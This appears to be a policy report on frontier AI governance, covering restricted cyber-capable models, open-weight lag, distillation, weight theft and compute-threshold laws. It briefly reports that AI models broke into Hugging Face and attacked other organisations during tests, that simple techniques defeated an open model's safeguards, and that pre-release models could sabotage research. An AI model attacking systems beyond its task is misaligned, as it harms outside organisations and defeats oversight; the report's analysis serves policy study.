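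Efficient models make large workforces of AI agents easier to hide. At Nvidia's benchmark rates, 100,000 agents would fit on about 1,740 GB300s, or 24 racks, and draw 1.6 megawatts. An analyst would be unlikely to spot that in satellite images, since it is far less than the 25-plus megawatts drawn by a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Even a million agents would draw less than that cluster, at about 16 megawatts. But the owner of the racks would know that someone had rented them, and 1,740 GB300s have far more computing power than 760 H100s, the threshold at which American rules on remote access begin to apply.

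A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about harms of this kind from totals, without reading anyone's requests. The regulator could not tell from the totals whether 100,000 agents were writing insurance software or sending fraudulent messages, so investigators would still need grounds to look further.

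## Access to models: closed services, open weights and distillation

A criminal who needs one copy of a model for a few days will hardly show up in anyone's totals, so the main obstacle is getting the copy. Developers of the most capable models guard against this by keeping the weights on their own servers. They lose that control if they publish the weights or someone steals them. Keeping the weights private also does much less to stop criminals once a rival publishes the weights of its own equally capable model.

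### What a developer can do while it alone holds the weights

A developer can check who its customers are before it lets them use a model. It can train the model to decline dangerous requests and run separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers. It can search its logs for misuse and close the accounts responsible. When someone finds a weakness in the safeguards, the developer can correct it for every user at once. It can also sell a model to only some customers, or hold it back.

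Anthropic used most of these powers with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and build exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, with little human help. This ability is useful to defenders as well as attackers, because a company that finds its own flaws first can repair them. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that it does not name. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

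According to *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's technical documentation, Anthropic also monitored these trusted partners with classifiers that checked for misuse but did not block anything. Blocking would have hindered their defensive work, since a defender testing a flaw makes much the same requests as an attacker.

The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, provided they met its security requirements. It said a general release would need much stronger safeguards than it or, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

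A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide to the next version, says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. A false alarm does less harm when the request is passed on, because an honest user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore block more requests, which may explain how it moved so quickly to a general release.

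### Who decided, and whom they left out

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In early June, about 200 organisations had them or were about to get them. Anthropic favoured organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, and estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a tool, and it also protects everyone who uses the partners' software. But small companies with their own code had to wait, as did most of the world's governments.

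Anthropic chose the members. It says it worked with partners, open-source maintainers and the US government before the expansion, but it does not describe any outside body that set the criteria or heard appeals. Several launch partners supply Anthropic with computing power, and one of them, Google, competes with it. Those companies maintain so much important software that any reasonable list would include them. But a developer that rations such a tool decides which businesses will be better protected, and it has a commercial interest in that choice.

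The government can also act through the developer. Anthropic reported that the United States had used its export control powers to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A single order to the company could cut off every user of both models, which no government can do once people have downloaded a model. The order did not end sales permanently, since Fable 5.1 went on general release on 1 September.

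Some people doubted that the restriction was about safety. InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which commenters asked whether it was marketing and recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had initially withheld. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

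Independent tests support Anthropic's account of what the model could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models' cyber abilities since 2023, counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it had seen. But it put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same group, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was available through an API from 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. Restricting one model therefore protects the public only to the extent that the safeguards on competing models hold.

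### Why publishing the weights ends these powers

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, without the developer's classifiers or logs. Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse requests. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer loses these controls permanently.

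A developer of open-weight models has these powers until it publishes the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners access to its new model, GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company delayed publishing the weights to complete its safety work.

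That work did not make the published model hard to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers report similar results. AISI met little resistance from GLM-5.2, the previous version, or from DeepSeek V4-Pro. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks and found that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

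Many customers want open weights because of this same loss of control. If the insurer with the old billing program ran an open model on its own machines, its records would never leave the building, and no supplier could change or retire the model mid-project. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work. Open models are cheap, too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

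### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The calculation uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high:

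lag at release = day the weights came out − day a closed model first reached the score

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

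The lag at release is the time between the first closed model at a given capability level and the first open model to match it. The current lag is how long ago closed models first reached the level that the best open models have today.

Other researchers have applied similar methods to different tests. *Open-weight models* collects several estimates published by Epoch AI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, covers hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes the case for open models and estimates how far they trail. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

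| Source | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, on 3 December | About 3 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
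| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Much of the spread comes from which ability is tested. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. A long attack requires a model to stick to a plan as well as to know about security, and AISI could not tell which of the two GLM-5.2 lacked. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

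Open models trail the frontier by longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or train it on leaked answers, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The difference may also arise because the private benchmarks cover abilities in which open models are weaker.

Mozilla did not compare release dates directly. It used METR's data on task length, and found that closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the lag is:

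5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

This smooths out the jumps between releases, but it depends on progress staying exponential. Mozilla also estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but both trends are too recent to support that forecast.

It is also uncertain whether open models are catching up or falling further behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and had shrunk to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest just a month later, in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025 and 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)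 concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5.

All of these figures may understate the closed developers' lead, because they leave out models that developers use only internally. Mozilla notes that the index it cites scored Fable 5 with its safeguards on, so the score reflects what the public can get from the model, not everything it can do. The safeguards may also partly explain why Z.ai's published results show GLM-5.3 beating Fable 5 on a test of finding known security flaws. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

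Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. Small users can therefore run such models without a data centre or a cloud account.

### Distillation

Followers may stay so close partly because they can learn from the leaders' models without having the weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a large set of questions and trains its own "student" model to give similar answers. The student learns from finished answers, which the teacher's developer needed long and expensive experiments to obtain. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can also learn the intermediate steps.

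The teacher's answers cost little compared with training. At Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, while the 10²⁶ FLOP training run described earlier costs about $160 million. The follower still has to train a capable model of its own before the answers are much use, and that model mostly improves at the kinds of tasks the answers cover.

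Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

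In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The technique is standard, but that does not address the American complaint, which is mainly about who may learn from whose model.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A lag of a few months fits both accounts, because a follower has to wait for others to release the models it distills and to publish the ideas it copies.

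Mythos Preview offers a partial test of whether restricting access to a model stops others from matching its abilities. Only vetted organisations could use it, so rivals would have found it hard to collect its answers in bulk. Yet GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability to build exploits, followed within about five months. This suggests that the restriction did not prevent others from developing the ability. Distillation may still have contributed, because GPT-5.5 and later Fable 5 were on general sale in the meantime, and a student model could have learned general programming skills from either.

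A developer that wants to prevent distillation has to watch for it in ordinary traffic. This is difficult because distillers want the same things honest customers pay for, such as good answers to programming questions. Showing less of the model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training another model, but it also makes the model's work harder for customers to check. If the people familiar with Chinese developers are right, such measures would lengthen the lag without making it permanent. They could matter more where export controls have made chips scarce, because distillation saves a follower some of the compute it would need to discover the same methods alone.

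### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets everything they would get if the weights were published, including a model without working safeguards. The theft may also happen in secret. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders knew that attackers could use it. If a foreign intelligence service had copied Mythos Preview in April, the Glasswing partners might have gone on believing that they had months to prepare.

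The standard proposal for preventing the theft of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the hardware supply chain. It then defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop at each.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate effort by the attacker |
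|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

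At these budgets, stealing a model looks cheaper than training one. An operation at the fourth level costs less than a tenth as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and the thief also avoids the much larger cost of the research behind the model. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but one server is enough for a single copy.

RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, letting fewer employees access them, and using hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. Nevo and colleagues judged that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need government help to do so.

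Security on this scale conflicts with selling the model widely. A developer with millions of customers needs copies of the weights in many data centres, and may depend on other companies to protect them. Members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own. But the members did not receive the weights, so adding 150 organisations increased the number of people who could misuse the model much more than the number who could steal it.

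### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered measures that could have stopped US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement denying it. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, summarises Amodei's position as being that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that sufficiently capable models should have to pass safety tests whether they are open or closed. By September, Mozilla was reporting that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

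Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a widely used open-source program for running websites, supports open weights. Much of the case for them rests on the danger of concentrating power. If only a few companies can offer capable models, everyone else depends on those companies' prices, rules and decisions about which models to retire. Safety rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow would strengthen their position without necessarily making anyone safer. Mozilla points to work that the market would not have paid for, such as speech models for the Māori language, whose recordings stay with the communities that provided them.

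Cost gives businesses a simpler reason to use Chinese models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). A ban on Chinese models would therefore impose a large cost on law-abiding American companies but do little to stop criminals, who could keep downloading them.

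The argument from misuse is that some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, and that no one can withhold them after publication. Buytaert accepts this in principle, and would let a government block a release if there is clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model was dangerous enough to block, but expected that one eventually would be.

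The condition that blocking a release must reduce the danger is the harder one for a single country to meet. The leading open models are Chinese, so if the United States blocked an American release, users could turn to a Chinese model of similar ability. American rules would have more effect if American developers led in open models, or if China adopted similar rules. Amodei's proposal has the same limitation, because a test required by American law binds only developers under American jurisdiction. The test would still prevent an American company from being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability.

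People also disagree about how much harm the current models do. In autumn 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. "Black October" followed, a run of critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP, a language used by many of the world's websites. At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

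Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since attackers must also get it to a victim and make use of what it steals. But GLM-5.3's first months are a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been released in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months before GLM-5.3 appeared, a head start they would not have had in April. Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not notice an attack at once. There are early signs of adoption. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

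### What a lead of some months is worth

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders less time than the company had expected. In June it thought that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models had arrived by late September. The 10,000 flaws that defenders found suggest that they could still use the months in between. If so, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went too far when it argued in June that open models were improving so fast that the debate over restricting Mythos hardly mattered.

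But finding a flaw protects users only after the maintainer confirms it and writes a repair, and users install that repair. AI has so far sped up the search more than these later steps, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, though the ledger may miss repairs that companies made privately to their own code.

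Publishing a security fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In the Firefox experiment mentioned earlier (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*), GLM-5.3's fastest working exploit took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which may still be too slow. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, so some products are better protected than others, at least for now. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them to users, and then send them faster.

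Defenders' lead over attackers has to cover the time to repair flaws as well as the time to find them. Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers have an equal one, and a company needs six weeks to repair a flaw and get the update to its customers. The company can search for about three and a half months and still repair whatever it finds in time. If the flaw is in equipment that a power station updates once a year, five months may not be enough to install even the first repair.

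Defenders also have to repeat the work with each generation of models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with the models from the spring and early summer, but by then Anthropic had stronger ones that could find flaws the earlier models had missed. A steady lag of five or six months can therefore protect software whose makers get the new models early and repair flaws quickly.

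## Rules for the companies that train frontier models

No law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and a competitor with an equally capable model could have started selling it that week. Legislators who don't want to depend on companies' voluntary choices have to decide which developers to regulate. The European Union, California and New York have done this largely by the number of FLOP used to train a model.

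### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer can estimate before training whether a planned model will cross it. For language models, a common approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token in the training data, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weight should change. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count toward the total.

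An early estimate of training compute is useful because nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and compute gives a rough forecast of ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that a compute threshold puts the burden on the few wealthy companies that can attempt large training runs and spares small firms and ordinary users.

A training-compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its supporters chose that figure to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that no research showed models become especially dangerous at that point.

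### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, but can argue that the model lacks the abilities that justify the label. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold.

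California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks, roughly, as single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with less revenue must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

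| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, protect weights | Publish safety plan and model reports; protect whistleblowers | Publish safety plan |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
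| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Neither state requires developers to get permission before they train or release a model. The fines also differ greatly. Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a fine of 3% of its annual sales would be about $2 billion, while California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of sales.

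Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. It may soon use these powers for the first time against OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three other organisations in similar circumstances. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies.

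### How well training compute tracks danger

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the best models' performance, which suggests that a compute threshold is a good way to identify the leading companies. It is less reliable for identifying dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. SB 1047 probably would not have covered either small model.

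As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, so the rules come to cover too many developers. Algorithmic progress could also let someone train a model as dangerous as today's best using less compute than the threshold, and the rules would miss it.

Caputo argued in early 2025 that most laws on frontier AI assumed developers would keep improving their models by making pre-training larger. But several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, perhaps because they were running short of good training text. They were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer, and to training data written by other models. The AI Act counts only the compute used for training, so it misses the gains from longer reasoning that Ord described.

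Caputo also expected more companies to reach the frontier if pre-training stopped producing gains. The leaders would buy fewer of the chips best suited to pre-training, so the price of those chips would fall, and other companies could catch up and compete to find the next improvement. A regulator could then no longer rely on knowing which few companies to watch.

The prediction about pre-training now looks wrong. Developers track pre-training with a measure called loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting unfamiliar text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity, a form of this measure, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The recent rate is based on only some of the 13 models, but a sevenfold acceleration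 is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training has stopped producing gains. Chips have not become plentiful either.

Caputo's criticism of thresholds is still sound, because pre-training can improve without using more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

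### What counts towards the total

When legislators first proposed thresholds, pre-training was thought to use about 99% of a model's training compute, so the definition hardly mattered. By mid-2025 industry observers were putting the share of post-training at 10–20% and expecting it to rise. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a legal definition now has to answer:

- Does the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data count?
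- If a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, do they count the repeated part twice?
- If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute that customers use count as training?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, does the law cover a new model that uses the design but stays below the threshold?

SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and an explanatory passage in the AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The difference could decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. The total is 10.5 × 10²⁵ with the synthetic data and 9.5 × 10²⁵ without it, so the model would cross a 10²⁶ threshold only if the synthetic data counts. Developers near the threshold have a reason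 to choose the counting method that keeps them below it, and regulators would have to audit their training records to catch them.

### How many models will cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The researchers projected the compute used by each year's largest training run, then used the historical pattern of smaller runs to estimate how many other models would pass the threshold.

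| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

A regulator might face more models than this, because Epoch AI left out obscure models and counted all versions built on one pre-training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as a single model.

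In the median scenario, only 11 models a year would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run in 2030. Most of the 235 would therefore be well behind the frontier, and a regulator with a small staff could spend much of its time on them. It could raise the threshold, but some of the models this exempted might still be able to do serious harm. The Commission can change the EU's threshold. In California, a state agency will recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

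Caputo suggests that regulators could group similar models and examine each new technique once, instead of investigating every company that uses it. China's government may be better prepared to oversee many developers because it is used to tracking them and has kept a registry of algorithms since 2021.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose that the law should cover companies based on how much they spend. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different sum or count only spending on compute. A company's budget changes more slowly than its training methods, and officials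 who are not AI experts can understand it.

They compare AI developers with banks. A pharmaceutical company develops a drug over many years, and the company seldom does anything that makes the drug more dangerous after it goes on sale. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly managed, so American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions. An AI developer likewise keeps changing its models and defending them against new attacks after release.

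This approach also covers conduct that has little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately might reveal nothing alarming, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

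Company-wide duties avoid the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. If a developer must make disclosures whenever it releases a new model, the rule has to specify whether a small update or a different scaffold counts. A company-wide rule could instead require the developer to report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and to report big decisions in between.

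SB 53 is already partly a law of this kind. It covers developers that use enough training compute, their revenue determines how much they must do, and some duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a mixture a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of counting FLOP.

### Small firms, foreign firms and incumbents

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier.

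Capable companies that spend little are harder to cover. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build exploits at a level close to Mythos Preview's, but the company's earlier spending on research compute was only $216 million, by Denain and Wu's figures. Excluding staff costs, that spending would have to grow almost fivefold to reach $1 billion. A $1 billion trigger could therefore miss Z.ai, which gave its model away, while covering Anthropic, which restricted its own.

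Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models far behind the frontier, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for that situation. They would still regulate the leading companies, because new dangers should appear there first. To limit the harm other models could do, they favour making power grids, hospitals and other critical systems harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models. They are wary of restricting who may possess a model, because this would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international agreement.

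Z.ai is also in China, which limits how well any of these laws can be enforced against it. The AI Act applies to developers anywhere if they offer a model in the EU, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale there. But a company that earns little in Europe would lose little from a restriction, and people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them. American states face the same difficulty with developers that do no business in them.

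Critics also worry that regulation will protect the companies that already lead. A spending threshold reduces this danger by exempting start-ups, and a safety plan costs little compared with a research budget of $1 billion. Licensing and constant inspection, like those for nuclear plants, would be a heavier burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this as the strictest possibility but do not endorse it. A few large companies could also gain influence over a regulator that depends on them for technical knowledge. Caputo warns that governments could make this worse by trying to preserve a bottleneck because it makes the industry easier to regulate.

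### Models that the public never uses

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model can come too late. Developers use their newest models internally first, often to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Before release, a model with a hidden flaw could sabotage that work, or a thief could copy a model's weights. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, so they would have occurred even if neither company had released the models involved.

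Those incidents have exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies could still have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to ask how safely a developer tested a model until the developer offers it to customers.

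California deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But developers write these summaries themselves, and the officials who receive them have little way to check whether anything important is missing.

Some developers have begun to let outsiders check on them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a plan, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to give independent evaluators access comparable to its own risk teams'. The evaluators would monitor measures such as how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

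The first results show that such access can reveal things that testing only released models cannot, such as why the models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

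However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected its evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. The redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, which makes it harder for outside researchers to challenge the conclusion.

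In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who work for a government and can demand records that a bank would prefer to keep private. Evaluators have only the access their contracts give them, and they cannot stop a training run. Those who want to return also have an incentive to stay on good terms with the company. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers. A law could remove some of these weaknesses by requiring companies to admit evaluators and protecting the evaluators'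 right to publish.

### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

Evaluators can judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate more easily if developers have agreed in advance when they need stronger ones. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing such an agreement on perplexity. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of how surprised it is by the token that actually comes next, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale:

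loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of log(probability of each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so both numbers fall.

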